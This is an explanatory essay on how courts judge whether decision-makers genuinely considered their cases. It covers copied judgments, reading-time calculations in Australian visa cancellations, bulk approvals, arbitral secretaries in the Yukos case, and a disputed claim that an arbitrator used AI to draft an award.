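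Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013) reports that Judge Brown kept the structure and every heading of counsel's submissions. On appeal, Lord Justice Underhill was inclined to accept the Crinions' calculation that 94% of the wording was unchanged. He called this "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never seen a judge base an entire judgment on one side's submissions in this way. The Court of Appeal still dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Brown had added barely enough of his own to show that he had considered the Crinions' side.

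Sir Stephen Sedley, who heard the appeal with Underhill, objected to such judgments for a different reason. He thought the main purpose of a reasoned judgment was arguably to tell the losers why they had lost, and a judge who copies their opponent's speech has not done that. This is a good reason to discourage copying, but it concerns how a judge explains a decision. Brown could have listened closely to both Crinions, disbelieved them for sound reasons and still written a judgment that didn't properly explain to them why they had lost.

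### Why courts tolerate it

McLachlin's reasons were partly practical. Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* quotes her remark that "Judges are busy" and notes her admission that in an ideal world they might put every proposition in their own words. She also relied on decisions from England, Hong Kong, Australia and the United States. English judges may copy even the reasoning that decides the case, but according to New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), they should acknowledge the source and make clear that they have fully considered the other side's submissions.

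Some people object to judges copying from lawyers' submissions. A year before the Supreme Court ruled in *Cojocaru*, Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a rehearing in another copying case, *University of Alberta v. Chang*. ABlawg, the University of Calgary's law blog, compares the two cases. A York University writer repeats ABlawg's complaint that copying moves the cost of writing judgments from the public to clients, who pay their lawyers to write reasons that a judge can paste. The York writer replies that courts can order the losing side to pay such costs, and that parties would wait much longer if judges had to write everything from scratch.

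The debate over whether judges should copy also affects what copying can prove. If careful judges often copy, a copied judgment does little to distinguish them from careless ones. Suppose that 60% of judges who thought a case through copied heavily, compared with 90% of those who did not (both figures are invented). Heavy copying is then only one and a half times as common among the careless judges. If the probability that a judge did not think the case through was 10% beforehand, discovering heavy copying would raise it to about 14%.

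*"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court*, from BC Injury Law, reproduces McLachlin's view that putting reasons into their own words helps ensure that judges have come to grips with the issues. She considered this the best practice in complex cases with disputed facts, and *Cojocaru* was plainly one. But she held that an appeal court could not overturn a judgment merely because the judge had not followed this practice.

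### Why 87% could stand and 47% fall

Groves had copied 87% of his paragraphs, and the Singapore arbitrators had admittedly copied 47% of theirs. The outcomes differed mainly because Groves copied from the case in front of him. The family's lawyers had written about this birth and hospital, and the defendants had contested their account at trial. The Singapore arbitrators copied from cases about other contracts. Two of the three contractors and two of the three arbitrators had not been involved in those cases.

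The source of the copied text also affects how much evidence a careless copier leaves. A lawyer's closing submissions have the right names, contract and law because the lawyer wrote them for that case, so a judge could paste them in unread without producing errors like those in the Singapore award. Someone who reuses an old decision has to adapt it, and each failure to do so leaves a visible error. The outcomes therefore establish that there was better evidence against Misra, not that Groves thought harder.

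Groves also had better evidence in his favour, because he had decided some points against the side whose text he was copying. The Singapore arbitrators had written plenty of new text, but they had not departed from the earlier results on the issues that all three arbitrations shared.

The legal test and the right of appeal, rather than the text, explain part of the difference. In Canada, a reasonable person who knew the circumstances had to *conclude* that the judge had not put his mind to the case. In Singapore, the observer only had to *suspect* a closed mind, and Groves's judgment might have failed that test. The Canadian defendants also had a right of appeal, which DJO did not. They lost their argument about copying, but four of them still escaped liability because the Supreme Court could correct the judge's mistakes.

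### Which copied passages are revealing

To judge whether anyone thought about a copied text, a court should look at the passages that decide the disputed issues. It should first set aside the parts that a careful person might well copy, such as agreed facts, quoted clauses and settled law. The overall percentage of copied text and the lack of attribution are not much use as evidence.

The best sign of thoughtlessness in those passages is a statement that cannot be right for this case, such as a term from another contract or an argument that nobody made. The contractors in Singapore said such mistakes were harmless because the result would have been the same. Even if that is true, the mistakes can still show that the arbitrators were not looking at the contract. Several such mistakes are stronger evidence than one. A careful editor who would miss one such mistake in five (another invented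 figure) would miss four out of four only once in 625 times if the slips were independent, and somewhat more often if he was tired or rushed.

An unanswered argument is harder to interpret. Singapore's courts do not infer from silence alone that an arbitrator ignored a point, because there may be another explanation. The inference is much stronger when the argument was new and the copied passage came from an earlier case, as with DJO's point about records, because the old text could not have addressed it. The arbitrators needed to add a response and did not. Identical reasoning for people in different circumstances, as in Yap's case, supports a similar inference for much the same reason.

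Departures from the source suggest that the judge thought independently, especially when they are findings against the side that supplied the text. But they are evidence only about the issue on which the judge departed. Groves chose his own figure for damages, which suggests that he had considered damages but hardly shows that he had considered whether a faster nurse could have saved the child from injury. The Supreme Court read his judgment as a whole, so his attention to some issues could count in his favour on others. Checking each decisive issue separately would be stricter, and probably better.

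Even that test would miss a judge who edits what he copies. To correct the names, update the clauses and change "it is submitted" to "I have concluded", he must have read at least some of the text, but he may never have asked whether the argument was right. To find that out, a court needs evidence from outside the document, such as how long he had the file.

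## Time, workload and access to the file as evidence

In *Carrascalao*, the 2017 visa case, the Federal Court of Australia used officials' emails to work out the longest time the Minister for Immigration could have spent on two files before he signed them.

### Two cancellations in one evening

Tomasi Taulahi had come to Australia from Tonga at the age of 12 and ran an earthmoving business with his wife. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor at seven and had lived in Australia for 41 years. Both had criminal records and past ties to motorcycle gangs, and the Minister had cancelled their visas in April and May 2016. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set aside the cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release. The Minister cancelled both visas again that evening, while the men were still in detention.

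Officials had expected to lose and had prepared for it. One warned the day before that the men would have to be released unless the Minister made new decisions quickly. Another told his office to expect "a lot of paper". An acting assistant secretary instructed colleagues to show the Minister "only the final versions" of the new submissions. The judges later inferred from that instruction that he had seen no earlier drafts, which hurt his case.

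| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:37 pm | Officials email the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, to the Minister's Brisbane office |
| 7:43 pm | They email the Taulahi file, about 330 pages |
| 7:49 pm | One of the Minister's staff texts that he should have it "sorted in 40 min" |
| 8:03 pm | The Minister's office phones to report typing errors in the Carrascalao papers |
| 8:08 pm | Officials send corrected Carrascalao papers |
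| 8:18 pm | The Minister cancels Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The Minister cancels Carrascalao's visa |

Somebody in the office was reading closely enough to notice typing errors, but there was no evidence that it was the Minister, and nobody said when the papers reached him. The judges allowed five minutes for printing, which put the Carrascalao file in front of him at 7:42 and the Taulahi file at 7:48. He therefore had at most 30 minutes for Taulahi. If he spent all of that time on Taulahi, he had 13 minutes for Carrascalao, six before the Taulahi file arrived and seven after he signed it. He had no more than 43 minutes for both files.

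The judges said they would not lightly find that a minister had failed to engage with a case. Such a finding needed clear evidence, and the court had to consider all the circumstances, including the amount and nature of the material and what the statute required. The judges thought careful reading was more important here because only the Minister could use the power and he did not have to hear from the men first.

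The Minister replied that officials had summarised the files for him and that he already knew the cases. The court accepted that both points could help him, within limits. A seriously deficient summary may suggest that a minister did not decide properly, and an argument, unlike a fact, may lose its force when summarised. A minister must also follow any advice in the summary to read the documents themselves, and officials had asked him in these summaries to record his decision "After considering all of the material". His familiarity with the cases counted for less because seven or eight months had passed and he gave no evidence of what he remembered. He had also relied on secret information in his first decisions, but not in these.

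The court concluded that 43 minutes was not enough for the active intellectual process the law required. It was more confident in this inference because neither the Minister nor his chief of staff had given evidence. It set both cancellations aside and ordered the men's release, seven months after the evening in Brisbane.

### Pages and reading speed

The judges did not calculate a reading speed, but their reasoning amounts to comparing the time available with the time needed:

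*minutes needed = pages × words per page ÷ words read per minute*

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review police applications for search warrants, cites research that people generally read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute. At an assumed 300 words a page, the 700 pages in the two files would take nearly 15 hours to read. The Minister had 43 minutes, or 3.7 seconds a page. Both files contained the same 65-page judgment, so he had about four seconds a page if he skipped the second copy.

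The calculation is less damning if he did not have to read everything. The court said he had to at least absorb the department's two submissions and review the two statements of reasons, which came to about 41 pages. On the same assumptions, that takes 52 minutes, and a somewhat faster reader could finish in 43. The finding against him therefore depends on the time he also needed to judge whether the summaries were enough without the attachments, and then to decide whether to remove two long-term residents from the country. He had also signed statements that he had given "full consideration" to all the information before him, which made it harder to argue that he had needed only the summaries.

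Reading time is only a minimum, because the formula leaves out time for thinking. An official who had too little time to read the necessary papers cannot have weighed them, but having enough time does not prove that he did.

Sometimes a court knows that an official never saw a document. Taulahi's lawyers emailed their arguments to two general mailboxes at 6:12 pm, and the officials handling his case did not see them until the next morning. Taulahi lost on this point because the Minister had no duty to consider unsolicited material that neither he nor his staff knew about. In the Douglas case, by contrast, the statute required the Minister to consider the papers he had not had time to read.

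### Can a minister consider part of a file?

The Australian barrister Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, agrees with the court about the 43 minutes but calls the rest of its judgment inconsistent. He argues that a court that finds a minister did not properly consider a case cannot then find that he considered parts of it. For example, the court rejected the complaint about the letter from Carrascalao's solicitor, but Donnelly says the judges had no logical way of knowing whether the Minister had looked at the letter, given how little time he had.

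The burden of proof, which had decided the point about the letter, explains much of this. Thirteen minutes is too short to read 370 pages but long enough to read a few, so the short time did not prove that the Minister had skipped the letter. Some of the men's other arguments were about whether the Minister's conclusions were reasonably open to him on the material, which does not depend on how long he thought.

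Donnelly's argument is stronger on the decision to give the men no warning. The men said that the Minister had never considered whether acting without notice was in the national interest. The court held that he had, because the reasons he signed included a sentence to that effect. Officials had drafted that sentence, and the Minister left it unchanged when he signed the reasons, on an evening when the court itself found he did not have time to form all the views the document attributed to him. The judges could have rejected the men's argument for lack of proof. Instead they found that he had considered the question, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their reasoning.

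### Eleven minutes, then an hour

*Carrascalao* was easy in one respect, because the emails showed when the files arrived. Frederick Chetcuti's challenge depended on when the Minister had started reading. Chetcuti had come from Malta in 1948, aged two, and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The Minister cancelled his visa in March 2017, then agreed that the court should quash that decision and prepared to make a new one.

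On 14 August 2017, staff put about 130 pages on the Minister's desk by 9:16 am. At 10:14 his office learned that the court had quashed the old decision, and at 10:25 he signed the new one. Chetcuti argued that the Minister had started on the papers only after the 10:14 message and so had spent at most 11 minutes on them. The Minister conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short, but said that he could have started at 9:16, which would have given him 69 minutes.

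The trial judge noted that one 46-page attachment had taken more than 20 minutes to read. At that pace the whole bundle would take about an hour, so the Minister could have read it in 69 minutes but not in 11. The judge dismissed the challenge because Chetcuti had not proved when the Minister began reading.

On appeal, in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), the Federal Court quashed the decision by two to one. The majority thought it more likely than not that the Minister had begun considering the papers after 10:14, because the department's submission had asked him to do so "following" confirmation that the old proceedings were over. He had also signed a printed statement that he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti. There was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The majority thought a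 minister who had spent long enough on the file would probably have noticed this mistake.

Justice O'Callaghan, in dissent, thought the Minister had probably read the papers while he waited, since the Minister knew the old decision was about to be set aside. An office record that the papers were for consideration "while awaiting notification" supported this view. Justice O'Callaghan also thought the Minister's failure to delete standard words was not evidence of how long he had spent on the papers. That seems right, since a minister who had read for an hour could easily have left them in.

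The majority's reasoning about the missing witness was stronger. The Minister argued that a busy minister's absence from court should not be held against him. The judges did not have to decide that, because he had also not called his office's liaison officer, who could probably have said when he started. When the law excuses officials from testifying, their silence proves little, but a court can still draw an inference from the failure to call someone else who was there.

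On 2 July 2019, the day Chetcuti won his appeal, a new immigration minister cancelled his visa for the third time. This cancellation survived legal challenge. In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), Justice Bromberg accepted that the Minister had spent an hour on more than 160 pages. The written record showed that the Minister had begun at 1 pm the day before the cancellation, and after he signed, an official asked his office to confirm the total time.

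At the earlier trial judge's pace, 160 pages would have taken about 70 minutes, so an hour was not quite enough to read everything. Bromberg did not decide the case on reading time alone. He said that a challenger wins if the time was too short even for a cursory job. But he rejected the Minister's argument that a challenger must show that proper consideration was impossible, because having time for a cursory job does not mean that an official did a proper one. If there was time for a cursory job but possibly not a proper one, a court has to look at the substance of what the official did. The Minister had a detailed submission to help him, and his reasons showed that he understood how long Chetcuti had lived in Australia and how hard removal would be. He had missed two mistakes in the draft, one about who had given Chetcuti a warning in 2012, but Bromberg thought them too minor to suggest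 that the Minister had not engaged with the case.

The two rounds show that an official who wants a decision to survive review should start before the deadline, record when he started, get an accurate summary and correct any mistake on a point that matters. Much of this would also improve the decision. But logging an hour of work is easier than spending an hour thinking, and the office whose conduct is in question produces the log.

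A minister can also pass the test while ignoring the best evidence. Shortly before the 2019 decision, Chetcuti's lawyer sent an expression of remorse and up-to-date medical records, which one official called "critical new information". Bromberg inferred that the Minister knew of this material and had at least an outline of it, but held that the Minister had no duty to consider it.

### Approval in bulk

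When one person approves many cases, a challenger may need to show only how many there were. After a tax raid in India, an officer can reassess several years of a taxpayer's income. Section 153D of the Income Tax Act requires a more senior officer to approve the draft order for each year before it takes effect. Shiv Kumar Nayyar had declared an income of about 1.8 million rupees for one year, and the tax officer assessed it at about 52 million.

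Neetu Nayyar, a taxpayer, used India's freedom-of-information law to find out how many cases a senior tax officer had approved on 30 December 2018, the day the officer approved hers and Shiv Kumar Nayyar's. The officer had approved 43 cases, 14 of which concerned the two of them. A tax tribunal held Shiv Kumar Nayyar's assessment invalid, and the Delhi High Court dismissed the tax authority's appeal in *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax-15 versus Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024). The court cited an Allahabad High Court ruling that an officer could not humanly have gone through the records of 85 cases in a day. TaxTMI's *High Court Upholds Tribunal's Decision* reproduces a ruling that reached the same conclusion about 38 cases.

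In an eight-hour day with no breaks, 43 cases would get 11 minutes each. But the number of cases can exaggerate the work, because seven years of one person's taxes may raise the same issue seven times. The tax authority also argued that the senior officer had been involved from the start, so there might have been little left to learn by December. The Delhi judges did not answer this argument directly, but relied partly on the approval, which covered seven years at once and did not mention that the officer had read the drafts.

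A sentence saying "I have read the drafts" would be easy to add, so it would prove little. Corrections are better evidence that an officer considered the drafts. The Income Tax Appellate Tribunal distinguished an earlier case in which the senior officer had approved draft orders subject to corrections marked on them, because it took the corrections as a sign that he had thought about the orders. Mistakes that remain after approval suggest that the officer did not. The Bombay High Court dealt with more than 30 approvals that an officer had given within minutes or a few hours, according to Taxscan. ABCAUS's *Over 30 approvals u/s 153D granted within minutes* reports that some of the approved drafts applied a higher tax rate to years before the provision containing it existed.

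Approval was much faster in an American debt-collection case, and the court did not have to infer the time because the reviewer admitted it. In 2011 the law firm Pressler & Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a debt. Bock settled, then sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, arguing that no lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the complaint against him. The lawyer responsible testified that he had spent about four seconds on it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that he reviewed 673 cases that day and approved 663. If he averaged four seconds per case, he spent about 45 minutes reviewing them all.

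In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey considered a law firm that prepared its complaints almost entirely through automation and non-lawyer staff. The case therefore closely resembles a person checking a machine's output. The court saw nothing wrong with the automation. The judge admitted that reasonable people could disagree about what counted as proper review, but held that "a four-second scan is not it". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission took the same view in a brief described in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015).

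An appeal court then sent the case back. The district court held that the lack of real review was a concrete enough injury for Bock to sue, and insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* reports that he won a second time. Neither the judge nor the regulators had to say how many seconds of review would have been enough. Most reviewers will take longer than this one did and be less frank about how they worked.

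### Three minutes for a search warrant

Judges themselves approve documents in bulk. In the United States, police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home, and the judge must first find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The suspect is not there to object, so the judge's reading is the main check on the police.

De Figueiredo and colleagues studied 33,465 applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020, which nearly 120 judges reviewed. The system recorded to the second when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided it. The researchers matched these times with the text of the approved applications. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it. They approved 93% of applications at the first attempt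 and 98% eventually.

At 238 words a minute, a reader gets through about 700 words in three minutes. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, and warrant applications contain a lot of standard wording they can safely skip. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), whose reporting inspired the study, found a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page application to search a massage parlor. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge who reviews an application quickly might be rereading a corrected version, or reading one of several applications that set out the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for resubmissions, repeated text and simple types of case, and still concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the applications they approved. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

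The timing data are better than anything the Australian judges had, but they measure only how long a document was open. If a judge opened an application and then answered the phone, the call would be counted as reading time. The true reading times are therefore, if anything, shorter than the recorded ones.

The 98% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, the police know what judges want, and prosecutors check some applications first, so even a careful judge might approve nearly all of them. The differences between judges are stronger evidence. Some took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, and some were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve. Judges review whatever comes in during their turn on call, so colleagues should see broadly similar applications over time. Differences this large suggest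 that the outcome depended partly on which judge was on duty, although they do not show which judges were right.

Finding that out requires reading the warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of the approved ones and found that some were unconstitutionally vague and others had important errors that the judge had missed. They did not attribute this mainly to bad judges. A Utah judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night, and a judge who rejects an application may soon be dealing with the same officer again.

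## Authorship: assistants, secretaries and suspected AI drafting

A challenger may also try to prove outsourcing by showing that somebody else wrote the decision. Courts have given this evidence little weight, because one person can write out a decision that another has made.

### The arbitrators who never opened the books

In 1877 John Shipman and William Fletcher, partners in a public-works contract in Washington, D.C., asked two arbitrators to settle their accounts. The work had cost the city about $237,000, and the arbitrators found the books too long and complicated to go through. Two accountants prepared a summary, and neither arbitrator looked at the vouchers. One arbitrator, F. L. Moore, later testified that "we had not time to go over the books ourselves" and that he had taken the summary's first figure, more than $44,000, as a fact.

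In *Shipman v. Fletcher* (1886), Virginia's highest court set the award aside, with two judges dissenting. Justice Lacy wrote that the arbitrators had "blindly subscribed the work of others". He also objected that they had sent both partners out of the room for quarrelling but let a man named Birch, who turned out to be sharing Fletcher's profits, stay to explain the accounts. Lacy spent more of his opinion on this than on the unread books. He did not address a point in the arbitrators' favour, that neither partner had objected to the accountants' summary.

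Everyone knew that the accountants had produced the figures, and this would hardly have mattered if the arbitrators had checked them. Moore admitted that they had not, which settled the point. Arbitrators today usually keep their deliberations confidential, so challengers seldom get such an admission.

### The "fourth arbitrator" in the Yukos case

Russia had no testimony like Moore's when it challenged the largest arbitration awards ever made. In 2014 three arbitrators ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* (2015), the tribunal's chairman, Yves Fortier, had told the parties in October 2005 that a lawyer named Martin Valasek would give the tribunal administrative help. Russia argued that Valasek had become a fourth arbitrator.

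Puertas and Álvarez, in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, describe Russia's evidence. In the second phase of the case, Valasek billed 2,625 hours, 58% more than the arbitrators' average of 1,661. The tribunal also had two secretaries, who billed 5,232 hours between them. Russia argued that the secretaries had handled the administration, so Valasek must have been doing more substantial work. *The Fourth Man* (2017), a blog post that takes Russia's complaint seriously, puts his bill at over a million dollars. The tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the institution handling the case, refused to give even a rough breakdown of his hours because they considered it part of the confidential deliberations.

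Russia therefore turned to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. An analyst collects texts by each possible author and measures habits that writers rarely think about, such as how often they use common words, where they put commas and how they build sentences. The analyst then looks for the author whose habits most closely match the disputed text, often passage by passage. Russia's two experts used software to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators.

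Carole Chaski concluded with more than 95% certainty that Valasek had written at least 60–70% of the three chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages. The other expert, Daelemans, put Valasek's share of the same chapters at 41% or more. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible, but the gap suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the method. An expert for the other side criticised Chaski's method.

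Stylometry has weaknesses in a case like this. A comparison limited to four people can pick the closest of the four even if a fifth wrote the passage. Heavy editing mixes the editor's style with the writer's. And if an arbitrator regularly uses assistants, some of the earlier writing used as a sample of his style may be theirs.

Fortier denied the charge when Venezuela tried to disqualify him from another case. He said Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions". *The Fourth Man* calls this evasive, because the awards run to more than 600 pages and have no separate parts labelled "reasoning" or "conclusions". But the statement is hardly an admission, and an unsuspecting reader would probably take it as a plain denial.

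The Dutch courts had jurisdiction over the challenge because the arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague. The district court there annulled the awards in 2016 because it found that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate. It therefore did not need to rule on Valasek's role, as Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* explains. The Hague Court of Appeal ruled on his role when it reinstated the awards in February 2020.

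The appeal judges assumed, without choosing between the linguists, that Valasek had contributed significantly to the three chapters, and held that Russia would lose anyway. A linguist could say who had probably written a passage, but not whether the writer had acted on his own authority or on the instructions of people who took responsibility for it. The judges thought the arbitrators could use Valasek's drafts if they checked them for correctness and completeness. Russia had not argued or proved that the arbitrators had accepted the drafts indiscriminately. The judges also refused to infer anything from Valasek's hours, since organising the material in so large a case could take a very long time. They faulted the tribunal for not fully telling the parties what Valasek would do, but did not think this serious enough to annul the awards.

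In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court sent the case to Amsterdam on another issue but rejected the complaint about the tribunal's mandate, which made the Hague ruling on the mandate final (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). By then, according to the law firm De Brauw (2024), Russia's only remaining ground was an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam judges rejected it. Wilts (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, reports that the Supreme Court ended the Dutch litigation on 17 October 2025 by upholding the awards.

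The Hague judges were right that writing a passage and deciding what it should conclude are different acts. But their test is very hard to pass. Russia had to show that the arbitrators had not checked the drafts, and the people who knew whether they had did not have to say. Puertas and Álvarez, who consider the judgment sound overall, concede that some readers may think it demands evidence that a challenger can hardly get. They suggest that tribunals should at least describe in general terms what their secretaries do. That would be a modest change, since a statement that an assistant spent 900 hours summarising the parties' arguments would not reveal what any arbitrator thought of them.

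### An email to the wrong person

An English challenge began with an email that the chairman of a tribunal misaddressed in March 2016. He meant to ask his secretary for a "reaction" to the latest letter from one side's lawyers, but he sent the question to a paralegal at those lawyers' firm.

Their client asked the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), whose rules governed the case, to remove all three arbitrators. The LCIA removed the chairman, but only because of comments he had made at a conference, and rejected the complaint about the secretary. The client then asked the High Court to remove the other two for letting the secretary do their job, relying mainly on the hours each person had spent on three procedural decisions.

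| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | Other two arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with another tribunal | 9 | 8.6 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Refusing to pause the case | 14 | 10 | 2 and 4.75 |
| Ordering more information about missing documents | 33 | 45 | 10 and 13.5 |

In *P v Q and Ors* (2017), Mr Justice Popplewell refused the application. He asked whether each arbitrator had spent enough time to do the work properly, and thought they all had. The first decision mostly recorded what the parties had already agreed. The third ran to 64 pages, but most of it summarised both sides' arguments, and much of the reasoning was repetitive. If an arbitrator had spent enough time, he said, the secretary's hours revealed little.

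This is a better way to use billing records than Russia's comparison with an average, because other people don't think less when a secretary doubles his hours. The Australian judges in *Carrascalao* likewise compared the Minister's time with his task rather than with his officials' hours.

The two arbitrators wrote that they had read the parties' papers and formed a preliminary view before they received the chairman's drafts, and nobody accused them of lying. Popplewell thought this should have ended the matter. He also accepted the chairman's explanation that the email had asked only for an update on outstanding issues, though that seems a generous reading of "reaction". He added that even a request for the secretary's opinion would not prove that the chairman had given up his own judgment.

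Popplewell still advised tribunals not to ask a secretary for anything that involves a view on the merits, because of the danger of inappropriate influence. He called this best practice, but held that an arbitrator could depart from it without failing in his duty. The law required each arbitrator to bring "his own personal and independent judgment to bear". His ruling may not extend fully to final awards, since the LCIA's rules allow arbitrators to leave procedural rulings to the chairman alone.

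### Is writing part of deciding?

Some arbitration specialists think courts should never accept a tribunal's review of another person's draft as sufficient. *The Fourth Man* quotes an expert opinion that George Bermann, a law professor at Columbia, gave in American litigation over the Yukos awards. He wrote that a secretary may not produce even a preliminary draft of an award's substantive parts, however carefully the tribunal reviews it afterwards. He cited a 2015 survey in which more than 87% of respondents opposed secretaries drafting those parts or discussing the merits with arbitrators.

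Popplewell cited a 2012 survey that seems to conflict with this result, since 45.2% of respondents were willing to let secretaries draft parts of an award. The two results may be compatible, because "parts of an award" can include the history of the proceedings, which few people mind a secretary writing. Fewer respondents to the 2012 survey (38.7%) would let a secretary analyse the parties' submissions. Some practitioners therefore seem to worry more about who weighs the arguments than about who writes the text. Gary Born, who wrote a leading treatise, holds roughly this position. He says that arbitrators can never delegate the task of evaluating evidence and submissions, but may use a secretary's draft of parts of the award if they review it carefully.

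The best argument for Bermann's rule is that writing tests a conclusion. The Quebec judge relied on this argument in the ARIHQ case. Someone who reads a finished draft sees only the version that seemed to work. The draft also already contains a result, so the reader needs a reason to reject it but can accept it without having any reason of their own.

Against this, Wolters Kluwer's *The Problem of Padawan* argues that arbitrators could reasonably write everything themselves when awards were a few pages long, but need help now that complicated ones run to hundreds. This shows only that help is convenient. A better argument is that on a three-member tribunal, one arbitrator commonly writes the draft and the other two comment on it. If deciding a case required writing the reasons, those two would not have decided it. Popplewell pointed out that courts with several judges work the same way.

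Bermann's supporters could reply that at least one person with the power to decide has then done the writing, whereas nobody with that power has when a sole arbitrator adopts an assistant's draft. That difference makes outside drafting riskier for a sole arbitrator than for a panel. But a sole arbitrator can still make a real decision by reaching a conclusion, explaining it to an assistant and then correcting the draft.

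Puertas and Álvarez read the Yukos judgment as allowing secretaries to draft substantive passages if the arbitrators give guidance first and scrutinise the draft afterwards. The order matters because a dated note of instructions would record what the arbitrator thought before the draft could influence him, which would make it better evidence of judgment than a clean final text. A breach of Bermann's rule is easier to define, but a court would still need to find out who wrote what. In the Yukos case, that took two linguists and left a wide range of answers.

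### An award finished before a holiday

People now often suspect that software wrote a decision. John LaPaglia, who buys PC games, claimed that Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, had used a monopoly to overcharge him. The arbitrator Michael Saydah heard his claim along with 22 others over ten days and ruled for Valve. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing in part that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI.

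LaPaglia's lawyer pointed out in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) that Saydah had told the parties he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. He had also mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. The last brief arrived on 23 December 2024, and Saydah issued his 29-page award on 7 January 2025, the day he was due to leave.

None of this is strong evidence. Saydah had heard the testimony himself. The transcript ran to about 2,000 pages, which would take about 42 hours to read at the pace assumed for the Australian visa files, so he could have reread all of it in 15 days and still had time to write. Many people would also use ChatGPT for a club article but not to decide a lawsuit.

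The petition's better evidence was a set of statements that, according to Morrow, had no basis in the record. One said that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with "more mature content like horror elements". Others described a cloud-gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition for the Chinese market. Morrow called Roblox a children's game with no horror in it, but its users publish their own games there, including horror games, so the sentence may well be true. But if nobody had mentioned this in the arbitration, Saydah got it from somewhere else, perhaps a chatbot, a web search or his own general knowledge. LaPaglia could fairly object to any of these sources, whoever wrote the sentence, because he had no chance to respond.

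The award also did not address LaPaglia's separate claim that Valve had sold him a defective game, although he had testified about it. LaPaglia cited this omission in his petition to argue that Saydah should not have combined the 23 cases. The omission suggests inattention at least as strongly as the line about Roblox does, but an arbitrator with that many claimants could forget one claim without using AI.

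A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. ChatGPT answered that its awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation suggested an AI had written it.

Valve replied that this was LaPaglia's only purported evidence of AI drafting, overlooking the statements from outside the record. According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve also argued that people write oddly and get facts wrong too. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reports in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* that Valve told the court an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had invented.

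Valve also noticed that the petition misquoted an 1853 case, *Bassett's Adm'r v. Cunningham's Adm'r*. Morrow had cited it for the rule that arbitrators cannot adopt other people's conclusions about accounts without examining the vouchers. But Justice Allen upheld the award in that case, and his opinion contains no such passage. The quoted words come from an editor's note in a later reprint and describe *Shipman v. Fletcher*. A legal website reproduces the note with the opinion, so a hurried lawyer could have made this mistake without AI. If that is what happened, the mistake supports Valve's own argument that people make strange errors too.

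In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because LaPaglia's claim did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a federal court to hear it. She did not decide whether Saydah had used AI or whether doing so would have mattered.

### Asking software who wrote it

ChatGPT's answer was weak evidence. A chatbot asked such a question generates a plausible answer from the text it is given, without looking up whether an AI system produced it. The faults ChatGPT listed are also common in the work of tired people. The petition gave no error rate for ChatGPT on this kind of question.

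Dedicated AI-text detectors are more systematic. Many learn the patterns that distinguish human from machine writing by training on large collections of both. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words more consistently than people do. AI companies can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that a matching detector can find. This works only if the company added one and nobody has rewritten the text too heavily.

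These methods can be unreliable on legal writing. Judges and arbitrators repeat standard phrases, which makes even their own prose predictable, and they often edit someone else's draft. An error rate that a developer measured on student essays may not hold for arbitration awards or for text from a newer model.

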